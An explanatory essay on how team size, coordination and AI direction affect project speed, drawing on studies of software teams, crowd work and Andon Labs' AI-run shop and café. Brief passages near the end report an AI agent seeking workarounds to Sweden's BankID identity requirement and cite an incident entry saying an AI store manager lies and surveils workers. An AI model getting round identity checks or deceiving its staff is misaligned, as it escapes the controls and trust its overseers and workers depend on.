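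Gut and Goldman found a problem in each method. Sornette and colleagues had averaged only periods in which the link between people and output was statistically significant. This excluded the periods in which extra people seemed to make little difference, which raised the average. Without the filter, the exponents were about 15% lower.

The problem in Scholtes's method comes from the early days of a project. Developers often write a lot of code in private before they publish it on GitHub, so months of work seem to appear in a few days while the team is still tiny. This makes small teams look extremely productive. When Gut and Goldman left out each project's first 330 days, the number of projects in which Scholtes's method found output growing faster than the team rose from 29 to 76.

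About half of the disagreement remained after these corrections. The share of projects with faster-than-proportional growth differed by 99 percentage points in the original studies, and by 49 when both corrected methods were applied to all the projects.

| Analysis | Total output when the team doubles | Total output when it grows from 10 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
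| Gote and colleagues, adjusted | 1.4 to 1.6 times | 2.0 to 2.4 times |
| Scholtes's team, all members | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

In all three analyses, larger teams produce more in total. The case that output per person falls is strongest for large teams, since even Maillart and Sornette no longer claim a more-than-proportional gain above 50 people. It is still unclear whether output per person falls in small teams.

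Successful projects attract contributors, so a large team may be a result of high output rather than its cause, and changing the sample or measure doesn't remove this problem. Even within a single week, an approaching release can bring out more developers and more commits. Sornette and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied survivors, projects active enough to be worth analysing. An AI deciding whether to hire another 50 people needs to know what those people would add, and finding out requires an experiment that sets team sizes and assigns people to teams at random.

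### Mapping typhoon damage in teams of up to 32

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 258 people recruited on Mechanical Turk to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Every team received the same 1,567 Twitter messages about a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines and had about an hour to find reports of damage, classify them and place them on a map. Members could see and correct each other's entries and talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves.

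The researchers checked 49 events by hand. They then scored each map from 0 to 1, combining the share of the team's reports that were correct with the share of the 49 events that the team had found.

People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people who worked alone, judging by the number and kind of actions they took. They also chose easier work, spending about half as much of their effort on classifying reports and more on discarding irrelevant messages, which took a single click. This happened even though each person's pay depended on their own active time as well as the team's score.

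The larger teams still made better maps, although many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that a smaller team would have done better. Average scores rose with the amount of labour throughout the range. Each extra hour seemed to add less than the one before, but this slowdown was not statistically significant.

Mao and colleagues also compared the teams with equal numbers of people working separately, since a team of 32 should beat one person. For this comparison, they pooled the reports of randomly chosen solo workers. With a few people, the pooled reports generally scored higher than a real team's map. But the pooled score peaked at about eight people and then fell, while the real teams' scores kept rising. Teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535, compared with 0.348 for pools of 16 or more.

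The pools did worse than the teams because nobody cleaned them up. At every size, they contained more of the real events than the teams' maps, but they also kept every mistake and duplicate. Team members could see that somebody had already entered a collapsed bridge, or had put it in the wrong province. The experiment therefore shows that checking and combining the results is valuable, but not that 16 people have to work together to do it. One careful editor working through the pooled reports afterwards might have done as well or better.

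The comparison also rests on only four teams of 16, four of 32 and 18 solo workers, so no pool could have more than 18 members. The large real teams therefore had more labour on average than the pools they beat, although the pooled scores were already falling as members were added.

Every team had one hour, so the experiment measured the quality of the map rather than the time needed to finish it. The closest comparison of speed is with the real disaster in 2012, when between 18 and 32 volunteers from the Standby Task Force worked through the same messages in about 12 hours. The largest experimental teams scored about as well in one hour, but the volunteers recorded their results in a different format, so an exact comparison is impossible.

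### Two and four people with the same Lego set

In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) randomly assigned business students to 34 teams of two and 33 teams of four, and timed each team as it built the same human figure from 50 pieces of Lego. The teams could study a finished model while they planned, but only one member at a time could look at it. The clock started when they began to build.

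The pairs used 36.3 person-minutes of labour on average, and the teams of four used 52.6. Dividing by the number of people gives an elapsed time of about 18 minutes for the pairs and 13 for the teams of four. Doubling the team therefore saved 28% of the time but used 45% more labour. If the work had divided perfectly, doubling the team would have halved the time and used no extra labour.

Twenty of the 67 teams had not finished after 30 minutes, when the class had to end. Staats and colleagues recorded 30 minutes for each of them, so the true averages must be longer. When the researchers left these teams out, the teams of four still used more labour than the pairs.

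A second experiment used a 188-piece set and gave every team time to finish. The 12 teams of two took about 36 minutes (72.4 person-minutes), and the 14 teams of four took about 28 minutes (111.5 person-minutes). This time, doubling the team size cut the time by 23% and increased the labour by 54%.

If Amdahl's law described these teams exactly, the serial share would be about 29% for the small figure and 37% for the larger set. A team of any size could then be at most 3.4 times as fast as one person on the small figure and 2.7 times as fast on the larger set. But results from only two team sizes can't show whether serial steps or coordination overhead caused the loss. If overhead caused it, a team of 20 might well be slower than a team of four, because space around a Lego figure is limited.

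Staats and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people expected this loss, so they asked 197 other students to predict the labour that each size of team would need for the second set. On average, these students predicted 50 person-minutes for two people and 47 for four, which means they expected no loss from the larger team. Of the 197 students, 84% underestimated how much more labour four people would need, as did 75% of the students who were about to build the set themselves. When the 197 students explained their predictions, 54% mentioned an advantage of having more people and 38% mentioned a disadvantage.

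Experience did not seem to prevent this error. Staats and colleagues also analysed 594 projects at a large software company, where trained staff estimated the hours of labour before work began. These estimates, too, fell further short for larger teams. A planner who trusts such estimates will tend to hire too many people and promise a finish date that is too early.

### Work split between sites

The Lego builders sat at one table, but the people an AI acts through may never meet. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus used a staff survey and records of individual software changes to measure how distance affected one software organisation with several sites. Changes involving people at more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar changes made at a single site.

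Distance seems to increase the number of people a task needs as well as the delay. *An Empirical Study of Global Software Development* (2001), an earlier paper on the same question, reports that work across sites needed more people than work of equal size and complexity at one site. The two results may be connected, because the others may have to wait for an answer from each additional person.

Herbsleb and Mockus compared similar changes, but managers had not chosen at random which ones to split. A change that needs experts in two countries may be harder in ways that the records don't show. The data also come from one organisation more than twenty years ago, before most of today's remote-work tools existed. The factor of two and a half therefore doesn't reliably predict the delay in a new project, but it gives some idea of how much time people can lose when they depend on colleagues at another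 site.

### Independent and interdependent work

The pump inspectors are even farther apart than those programmers, but none of them depends on another's work. This probably matters more than the distance or the number of people.

Scholtes's team found some evidence for this when it compared two of the larger projects it studied. One was a catalogue of more than 7,000 software libraries, in which a few people maintained each entry and had little reason to change anyone else's. When the catalogue's team doubled, total output rose by about 84%. The other was a framework for building websites, whose parts had to fit together and meet strict common standards. Its total output fell by almost half when its team doubled. The researchers picked these two because they had the smallest and largest losses in output per person, so most projects lie in between. Of the two, the catalogue is more like the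 1,000 pumps.

The measured losses suggest roughly how much time the pump plan could lose. If the workers loafed as much as the members of the largest typhoon teams, every visit would take 1/0.7, or about 1.4, days. If instead the pumps were as interdependent as typical open-source code, each doubling of the team would multiply its output by only 1.5, a figure within the adjusted range that Gote and colleagues found. A thousand workers would then get through the visits as fast as 57 people who lost nothing to coordination.

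| Assumption | 100 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 62 days | 44 days |
| 30% less effort per person | 71 days | 45 days |
| Output rises 1.5 times with each doubling | 177 days | 77 days |

Loafing adds nine days for 100 workers but only about one for 1,000, because the permit and the parts take up most of the larger team's schedule. Loafing may not happen at all, since an inspector who is alone with a pump can't leave the work to somebody else. Interdependence causes a far larger loss than loafing does. Even so, a team of 1,000 would finish 100 days sooner than a team of 100, at ten times the daily wage bill.

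None of these teams had an AI coordinator. The typhoon mappers had to organise themselves within the hour, and the Lego builders made their own plans. The teams may therefore have lost some time to poor organisation, which a better coordinator could have avoided, and some because the work could not be divided. The experiments did not separate these two causes.

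## Complex work divided among strangers

An AI that hires people online will mostly direct strangers, who don't know each other's habits and may never work together again. Several groups of researchers have organised work this way, often using software for part of the managing. In the simplest cases, the organiser only has to collect the results.

### Ten balloons in nine hours

In December 2009, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places around the continental United States and challenged the public to find them all. A senior intelligence analyst had called the problem impossible by conventional methods. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

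*Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) explains how the team recruited its searchers. The team promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. Since each payment is half the one before, the payments for one balloon always total less than $4,000, however long the chain.

A simple finder's fee gives people a reason to keep quiet, because every new searcher is a rival. A single referral fee helps, but *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) points out that it encourages people to tell only those who might be interested themselves. The recursive reward also makes it worth telling somebody who would never look for a balloon but knows a lot of people.

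A searcher can expect to earn more by recruiting others, even when this reduces everyone's chance of finding the target. Suppose three people are looking for one balloon, each is equally likely to find it, and two of them each have a friend who could join. If neither recruits, each of the three expects $667. If only one does, the recruiter expects $750 and the other $500. If both do, each expects $600, which is less than if neither had. But each does better by recruiting, whatever the other does, so both recruit, and the organiser gets five searchers instead of three. Pickard and colleagues prove that the same holds in much larger groups, provided no one person's recruits would make up more than half of the total.

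The MIT team signed up almost 4,400 people in the roughly 36 hours before the balloons went up. There were 845 recruitment chains, and each person who started one brought in about four others on average, counting friends of friends. The largest had 602 members. The waits before recruits signed up followed an exponential distribution, without the very long delays that Barabási found in email. Pickard and colleagues didn't know whether the reward was the reason.

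Recruitment therefore took about four times as long as the search. It did not delay the team, because DARPA had announced the contest in October and everyone had to wait for the balloons. An AI that started recruiting only when it needed the answer would have taken about 45 hours instead of nine. Still, the team's recruiting speed makes the pump plan's two days for recruiting and briefing 1,000 workers seem less optimistic, although promising to report a balloon is a much smaller commitment than spending a day at a pump.

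The scheme has a weakness that would matter more in a longer project. Someone who finds a balloon can invent a chain of recruiters and collect their shares too, up to nearly the whole $4,000. Pickard and colleagues saw no successful fraud of this kind, perhaps because the contest ended before anyone thought of it.

One win also can't show how much of the speed came from the reward. Between 50 and 100 serious teams took part, and about 350,000 people were involved in some way, if only by being ready to report a balloon. Later contests went less well. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), a ten-year retrospective on the balloon contest, cites a news report on CLIQR, another DARPA challenge, which nobody won.

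In the Tag Challenge of 2012, teams had to find five people playing suspects in an international manhunt. According to *Targeted Social Mobilisation in a Global Manhunt* (2013), the winners used a recursive reward again and located only three of the five. A person is probably harder to find than a balloon, which stays in one place and is meant to be seen. A plan that needed all five would have been unfinished when the contest ended.

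### Splitting a job and merging the pieces

People writing an article together have to divide the subject and then make the parts fit, whereas balloon sightings only need to be checked and added to a list. A *crowd workflow* is a planned sequence of small tasks in which software passes the results of one task to the workers on the next. In a common version, someone splits the job into parts, many people work on the parts at once, and others merge what they produce.

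In an early test on Mechanical Turk, one worker wrote the outline of an encyclopedia article about New York City. Others each found a fact for one of its sections, and a third group turned the facts into paragraphs, which the software joined. The five articles produced this way took an average of 36 tasks and cost $3.26 each. Other workers rated their quality 4.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.75 for eight articles by single authors who received about the same pay.

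However many workers are available, such an article needs three tasks done in a row. If all the tasks took equally long, a crowd could finish the 36 tasks in the time it takes to do three, a speedup of 12. A mistake in the first task can also affect the later ones. One article had a bad outline, which harmed everything that workers built on it. Asking several people for outlines and another person to combine them would reduce that risk, but it would add a fourth task to the sequence.

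A different workflow sorts large collections of items into categories, using tasks as short as 20 seconds. It needed about six times as much human labour as an expert, and its categories were 80% to 90% as good. But because many people could work at once, it could finish in as little as five minutes, while experts needed hours or days.

Programmers now link calls to language models in a similar way, using the output of one call as the input of the next. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveys 107 papers on the two methods and argues that both deal with errors in much the same way. This suggests that an AI could take over some stages of a crowd workflow. If it wrote the outline and the paragraphs itself, people would only have to collect the facts, and the chain of human tasks would shrink from three to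 one.

### Working at once or one after another

A crowd can also improve a piece of work step by step, as Wikipedia's editors do, but each person must wait for the previous one to finish. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this waiting leads to better results.

For each of 30 photographs, six workers on Mechanical Turk wrote descriptions independently, and the researchers used votes to pick the best. Another six worked in sequence, each starting from the best description so far. The final descriptions scored 7.9 out of 10 when people worked in sequence and 7.4 when they worked separately. Those written in sequence were longer, since people who start from an existing description can spend their time adding to it, and the difference in length was enough to explain the difference in scores.

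Workers spent about 211 seconds on a description under either method. Six working in turn therefore need at least 21 minutes, plus time for the votes in between, while six working at once need three and a half minutes before the voting. Working in turn gains the extra half point but makes the writing take six times as long. Two rounds of three writers would take about seven minutes and might keep part of the improvement.

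For other tasks, the benefit of working in sequence was less clear. When workers suggested names for six invented companies, those who could see earlier suggestions produced slightly better names on average, 6.4 against 6.2. But for four of the six companies, the best name came from people working separately. Six companies are too few to prove much, but someone who needs only one good name has little reason to wait for people to work one after another. When workers tried to read blurred text, a plausible wrong guess could mislead everyone who came later.

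### Teams of experts on a fixed plan

Designing and programming an app takes more than small tasks that anyone can do. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to organise paid experts. A *flash team* is a small group from an online marketplace that follows a chain of defined tasks. Each task has a required input, a required output and one person responsible for finishing it. The researchers' software, Foundry, notifies people when their task can start and recalculates the start times of later tasks if somebody is late.

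The researchers used these teams to turn rough sketches into working prototypes of mobile web apps. A designer drew the screens, a usability specialist criticised them, and the designer revised them. A programmer then built the app, the specialist tested it with users, and the programmer improved it. The first app took three people 31.5 hours, not counting sleep and breaks, because each task had to wait for the one before.

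For the second app, criticism and programming both began as soon as the first drawings were ready, and the number of programmers could grow from one to three. That app took 18 hours and cost $1,270, compared with $744 for the first, so the team saved 43% of the time but spent 71% more money. This comparison is rough because the apps were different. The largest project combined nine flash teams, which built three lessons and a website for online courses in a little over 19 hours of active work, for about $3,800.

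Retelny and colleagues then ran an experiment in which six teams, with 22 experts in total, had to build the same party-planning app. Three teams followed a fixed plan in Foundry, and three made their own plans.

| Team | People | Total hours of work | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 4 | 11 h 2 min | 17 h 16 min |
| Fixed plan | 3 | 13 h 52 min | 24 h 10 min |
| Fixed plan | 5 | 14 h 13 min | 23 h 51 min |
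| Own plan | 4 | 14 h 30 min | 37 h 3 min |
| Own plan | 3 | 29 h 20 min | 12 h 24 min |
| Own plan | 3 | 27 h 30 min | 37 h 1 min |

The teams with a fixed plan used 45% less labour on average. Members of the other teams often invented extra work while they waited for a colleague. The teams with a fixed plan also took about 24% less time to finish, but the team that finished first had made its own plan. Its three members put in more hours than any other team, but on average more than two were working at once.

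The fixed-plan teams did 39 hours of work over 65 hours, so for at least 40% of that time nobody was working. People slept, took breaks or had not yet started the next task. An AI that wants to finish early should therefore consider these gaps as well as the hours of work. Retelny and colleagues suggest hiring people in different time zones, so that one can continue while another sleeps.

With only three teams on each side, one unusual team can change the averages a lot. The experiment also had no teams with a human project manager, so it can't show whether the software does better than a good manager.

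### Roles in place of acquaintance

People who have worked together for years know who to ask and what to expect. Film crews and disaster-response teams often manage without that shared history because their members know what each job involves. A sound recordist who has never met the camera operator still knows what a camera operator does. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to larger groups of online workers.

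A flash organization gives each worker a role, such as web designer, and places the role in a hierarchy. When somebody finishes a task, the person one level above accepts it or sends it back. Three leaders from outside the research group each had six weeks and a budget to run one. The first organization built a system for ambulance crews to report injuries to a hospital before arriving. Another made a storytelling card game with its own app, and the third built a website for planning workshops at the consulting firm Accenture.

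The three projects together employed 93 workers in 24 teams, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. All three met their goals within the six weeks, and outside experts judged the products acceptable. If each project used the full six weeks, those hours amount to four or five people working full time on each, although an average of 31 people took part. Most did a few tasks that needed their particular skill. The gain over a single worker was therefore closer to fivefold than thirtyfold, assuming one person could be found who programmed, drew and wrote poems.

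The software emailed everyone on a list of suitable workers, and the first qualified person to respond could have the job. Hiring this way took a median of 13.7 minutes, compared with 15 hours when a leader chose someone personally. But as with the balloons, much of the recruitment happened before the timing began, because the people on the lists had already completed a one-to-three-hour test, which an expert had checked.

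Familiarity was still useful even when work was divided into roles. The leaders could have hired a new person for every task, but they often rehired people who already knew the project, which saved them from explaining it again. Valentine and colleagues acknowledge that strangers work less effectively than teams whose members know each other. Their study had no comparison group, so it shows that strangers can finish such projects in six weeks, but not that an ordinary company would have taken longer.

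### When the plan has to change

Valentine and colleagues had first tried to run these projects as flash teams. The teams "kept failing" because nobody could divide the whole job into tasks in advance. What people learned from one task changed what the next one should be, and a fixed workflow did not allow for such changes.

Any worker in the flash organizations could copy the current plan, edit the tasks or roles, and send the new version to the person above for approval. The three projects had 566 such changes, almost one for every task. Only 9% came from the leaders, while 68% came from the heads of teams and the rest from other workers. An AI that let no one else change the plan might therefore miss a lot of what its workers discover.

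Some changes came from mistakes in dividing the work. The makers of the card game hired 12 poets to write verses for the cards, then realized they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to unify the verses. Dividing the writing saved time, but it added a merging step that would not have been necessary with a single poet.

Others came from users. When ambulance crews tried the first version of their app, it turned out not to suit the most serious injuries, and the redesign added 15 tasks. More programmers could not have done those tasks earlier, because nobody knew about them until there was a version to test.

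The Accenture project came closest to the situation Brooks warned about. Feedback from users changed the requirements and delayed the work. The leader hired six more developers but was soon worried about the deadline and the budget again, and the teams cut back what they had promised to deliver. The new developers may have helped, since the project did finish, but they were not enough to avoid the cuts.

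Changing the plan also takes time, because somebody has to review each proposed change. Some workers complained that more careful planning at the start would have meant fewer changes. For small repairs to the software, people stopped updating the task list and agreed among themselves who would fix what.

A workflow can allow for some changes in advance. In another experiment on Mechanical Turk, workers wrote short stories by repeating a fixed cycle in which they chose a broad goal for the next revision and divided it into small tasks. The stories were better than those from a workflow in which people improved the text one after another.

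For most of the pump plan, a fixed workflow is probably enough, because one inspection rarely changes how the next should be done. The risk is a mistake in the instructions that everybody follows at once. Suppose the inspection form leaves out a measurement that the permit office needs. If the AI notices that evening, the 1,000 inspectors can go back the next day, which delays the plan by one day. The delay grows to 31 days if nobody notices until the end of the office's 30-day review. The AI could avoid this by asking the office to check one completed form before sending out the other 999 inspectors.

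## What changes when the coordinator is an AI

Under one human manager, the pump plan was fastest with about 316 workers, because each worker needed ten minutes of the manager's time and had to queue for it. An AI can run many copies of itself at once, as commercial chatbots already do to serve different customers, so every worker could talk to a copy straight away.

### A copy for every worker

The copies could share one record containing the list of villages, the instructions and everything the workers have reported. If an inspector calls about a valve that the instructions don't mention, the copy that answers adds a note, and the other copies can use it in their next calls. The inspectors don't have to talk to each other, even when something unexpected comes up.

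Each briefing still takes ten minutes, but all of them happen during the same ten minutes.

| Coordinator | Workers | Wait for the last briefing | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 316 | 6.3 days | 55 days |
| One manager and 32 foremen | 1,000 | 1.3 days | 45 days |
| An AI with a copy for every worker | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 44 days |

The AI finishes 11 days sooner than the lone manager but only about one day sooner than the manager with foremen. The general briefing, the permit and the parts take 42 days in all three cases.

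The AI has a larger advantage in answering questions that come up during the work. Suppose every inspector calls twice a day, for three minutes each time. A manager working eight hours could take 160 calls, enough for 80 inspectors. A thousand inspectors would make 12.5 working days' worth of calls each day, and many of them would be waiting beside a pump for an answer. Thirty-two foremen could handle the calls in about three hours each, while the AI's copies could answer every call as it came in.

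The AI can also combine the reports faster, but this saves less than an hour in a plan of 44 days. The tree of human managers needed at least 55 minutes to combine 1,024 reports that took five minutes each to read. If a copy of the AI reads a report in one second, the same tree needs 11 seconds.

Copies of an AI can also conflict with each other. Two copies might book the last van at the same moment, just as two human foremen might, although a computer can usually settle the conflict in a fraction of a second. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research on AI agents and concludes that organising several of them into a team lets them specialise, but adds expense and correlated failures, in which the agents tend to go wrong together. Two foremen who misread an instruction would probably misread it in different ways and might notice when they compared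 notes, whereas copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake.

Zhu and Cai also point out that a system that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it has to succeed every time. Suppose a copy briefs a worker correctly 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad briefing among 1,000 workers is 63%, and one useless report is enough to hold up the permit application. If the errors are correlated, the AI will get all 1,000 briefings right more often, but when it fails, it may have to send hundreds of people back.

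### What the workers still have to do

An AI can write 2,000 words of instructions in seconds, but an inspector who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes to read them. Understanding them takes longer, so the plan keeps the two-day briefing. A copy of the AI could test each mechanic and skip what that person already knows. This would help the experienced mechanics, but the plan still has to wait for the slowest learner. The AI also can't shorten the trip to the village, except by choosing someone who lives nearby.

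Workers also have to be awake. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI systems by putting them in charge of small businesses. At its café in Stockholm, baristas make and serve the coffee while an AI agent called Mona oversees almost everything else (AP, 2026). According to PC Gamer, Mona often messaged the baristas when they weren't working. Working all night doesn't save an AI time if the next step has to wait for a barista to read its message in the morning.

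Some steps require a person to prove who they are. In Sweden, people usually need BankID, an app linked to a citizen's identity number, to sign a contract or apply to an authority. Mona could not get a BankID and had to look for workarounds, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, a Hebrew news report.

People can also ignore an instruction. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes two examples from the magazine IEEE Spectrum about Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs's shop in San Francisco. Luna sometimes asks a clerk to check something in the back, but the clerk doesn't always go, because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. A clerk who can see the cover can ignore the request, but if 1,000 copies of an AI sent the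 same mistaken request to 1,000 inspectors who had never seen the pump before, many would probably try to carry it out.

### Ten times the output

An AI coordinator might also help each worker get more done. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that AI direction of human labour could raise total physical output about tenfold, before robots do most of the work. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch and advise them as they worked. It could also improve how whole factories run, and adjust a complicated project as people finished early or fell behind. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and say that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect how quickly this happened.

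Davidson and Hadshar reach their estimate by multiplying three factors: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations, and 2 for a larger number of manual workers. This gives 12, which they round to 10.

The first factor assumes that an AI could bring the average worker close to the level of the best. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of output was 20% of the average. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A second study implies 1.9 times as much. Davidson and Hadshar also mention that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but this compares the top of a pay range with the bottom rather than with the average.

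Critics have objected that this calculation assumes that no workers are many times better than the rest. If a few are, and an AI could teach everyone to work like them, the factor of 2 would be far too low. One reply is that studies usually find workers' output to be close to normally distributed, and that clearly lopsided distributions appear mainly in elite knowledge work.

The shape of the curve matters less than the objection suggests, at least if the measured spread is right. With the same average and standard deviation, a log-normal curve raises the first study's figure from 1.6 to 1.8 and the second's from 1.9 to 2.3. The factor would be much larger only if the studies had missed the exceptional workers altogether, or if the true curve had a far heavier tail. That is possible, because many measures of performance have a built-in ceiling. For example, if an employer counts at most one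 repair per day, a mechanic who could do ten still scores one.

It is also unclear how much of the best workers' advantage an AI could pass on to other workers. An AI can tell a mechanic through an earpiece which bolt to loosen first, but it can't give the mechanic a stronger grip or twenty years of practice.

For the second factor, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers on differences between firms. Improving a firm by two standard deviations would raise its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7 times. They use two standard deviations here instead of three because an AI without advanced robots could improve planning much faster than it could replace old machinery. This factor probably overlaps with the first. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two factors counts part of that gain twice.

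The third factor depends on many office workers losing their jobs to AI and taking up manual work. Worldwide, manual workers far outnumber office workers, so there may not be enough office workers to double the manual workforce. Many of them might also prefer to live on savings or benefits. For a single plan, this factor only makes more people available to hire, which doesn't help an AI that already has a worker for every pump.

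Without the third factor, each worker would do six times as much work. The table shows how the pump plan would change if every inspection and repair took a sixth of a day.

| Workers | Usual pace | Six times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 242 days | 75 days |
| 100 | 62 days | 45 days |
| 1,000 | 44 days | 42 days |

A sixfold improvement saves 167 days for a team of ten but less than two days for a team of 1,000. Better workers shorten a project just as more workers do, and both stop helping at the same point.

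The gain in output could be much larger. A hundred ordinary workers need 62 days to repair 1,000 pumps. A hundred workers going six times as fast could repair 6,000 in that time, if the permit office and the parts supplier could handle the larger job without taking longer. But the first village would still have to wait for the permit and the parts. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much more the economy could produce, and a tenfold rise in output doesn't mean that any particular project would finish in a tenth of the time.

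But their idea of live advice might shorten one of the fixed steps. If a mechanic could learn the job from an AI during the first visit, the plan might not need a separate briefing. That would save up to two days, which is more time than 1,000 workers would save by working six times as fast.

### Jobs posted by software

RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can hire people, gives some idea of how quickly a program can find workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the first appeared. One listing can ask for many workers, so the 303 jobs offered 12,049 places in total, and some social-media campaigns offered 500 each.

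Only 295 of those places, or 2.4%, had been filled. The paper reports 97.4% because it divides the 295 filled places by the 303 jobs. Workers may have filled some of the empty places later, since 168 of the jobs were still open.

A shortage of willing people was probably not the main reason. The site registered 539,000 workers within two weeks of launching. The paper reports 50,953 applications, but its breakdown by how the jobs were posted (through the website or software) adds up to 29,953. Even the lower figure means more than 100 applications for every filled place. An AI that needed 1,000 people might therefore find applicants quickly but then lose time choosing, instructing and paying them, which are the coordinator's jobs.

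The number of filled places is also a poor measure of the work done. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some employers take the work submitted with applications and never hire anyone. This is fast and cheap for the employer, but people who have worked for nothing are unlikely to apply again, and an AI would need them if it had to arrange a second round of visits.

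People posted most of the jobs, as far as the records show. Of the 303, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through connections meant for software. We can't tell exactly how many came from AI agents from these numbers, because a person can write a short script to post jobs through a software connection, and an AI can operate a web browser. The site's labels don't help, because they listed the employer as human for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through software. YeckehZaare's later count of 72 listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots may therefore be too low.

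Some of the posting was clearly automatic. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. At that rate, a program could post a separate job for each of the 1,000 pumps in under eight hours, although one listing with 1,000 places would work as well. Faster posting did not speed up hiring. In the paper's breakdown, jobs posted through software filled 0.3% to 0.4% of their places, compared with 1.1% for jobs posted on the website. The breakdown's overall rate of 0.8% conflicts with the 2.4% above, so this is only weak evidence that software was no better than people at turning applicants into workers.

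A system called GroundAssist comes closest to the AI coordinator in the pump plan. In at least seven job listings, it asked workers to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers in a fixed format to a web address, where a program would collect them. The callers would not need to know about each other, and no person would need to read the results. If the system had 1,000 organisations to check, it could use 1,000 callers at once. The listings don't show whether anybody made the calls.

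Another account, apparently an AI agent, wanted someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Using more than one courier would not have saved time.

### AI managers with human staff

Some people doubt that an AI could learn to manage large groups of people. Besides being persuasive in conversation, a manager has to remember what everyone agreed to do last month and notice when somebody stops doing it. Andon Labs's shop and café test these abilities over several months, but with only a few workers.

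Hiring went fairly well. Andon Labs leased the shop's premises and gave Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a company credit card and the task of making a profit. Luna advertised for staff online and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna then hired two full-time workers. At the café, according to Fortune (2026), a lead agent with several sub-agents posted the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. In both cities, Andon Labs's agents hired staff without a human recruiter, though the company is the legal employer of the shop's workers.

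Luna made some mistakes, such as trying to hire somebody in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shop, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). This is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and an AI wrote its summary.

Luna's 20 interviews took between one hour 40 minutes and five hours in total, which a human manager could fit into a day. Twenty copies could have finished them in 15 minutes, but only if all the applicants had been free at the same time. The hiring therefore shows that an AI can do one recruiter's job, but it isn't evidence that an AI can do a thousand recruiters' jobs at once. Luna's daily work was on a similar scale. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice on Andon Market's own website, mentions dozens of decisions a day. Most involved no human, but Luna referred problems such as broken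 tools to what it calls "the Board".

Luna was much worse at following up. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after the staff of Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. The staff reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

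Accounts differ on how lenient Luna had been, though they may cover different workers. Stan reports months of warnings and extra training before the dismissal, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) counts 27 late arrivals without a warning from Luna. Luna was still lenient on a newer model. In July, running on Claude Fable 5, it recorded "no issue" after an employee announced a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late.

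Opening a shop late does little harm if it has few customers, but one late inspector can delay the permit for the pumps. Haas and colleagues found that replacing consistently slow workers sped up online tasks, but an AI can do that only if it keeps track of who is slow.

Ordering caused more obvious trouble. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large unnecessary orders and problems with the staff schedules in the shop's first two weeks. At the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it also tried to replace them with 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. These examples come from Andon Labs's own report, which Willison (2026) quotes. Mona sometimes missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas bought bread at a supermarket or had no sandwiches to sell.

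Such mistakes can add days to a plan that depends on parts. If the AI orders the wrong valves for the pumps and finds out when they arrive, the mechanics have to wait another ten days for the right ones. That delay would be almost as long as the time the AI saves over the lone manager. One barista told the Swedish press that Mona would have struggled without somebody there to correct things. The baristas could catch her mistakes because they saw every delivery, but a mechanic in a distant village would see the wrong valve only when trying to fit it.

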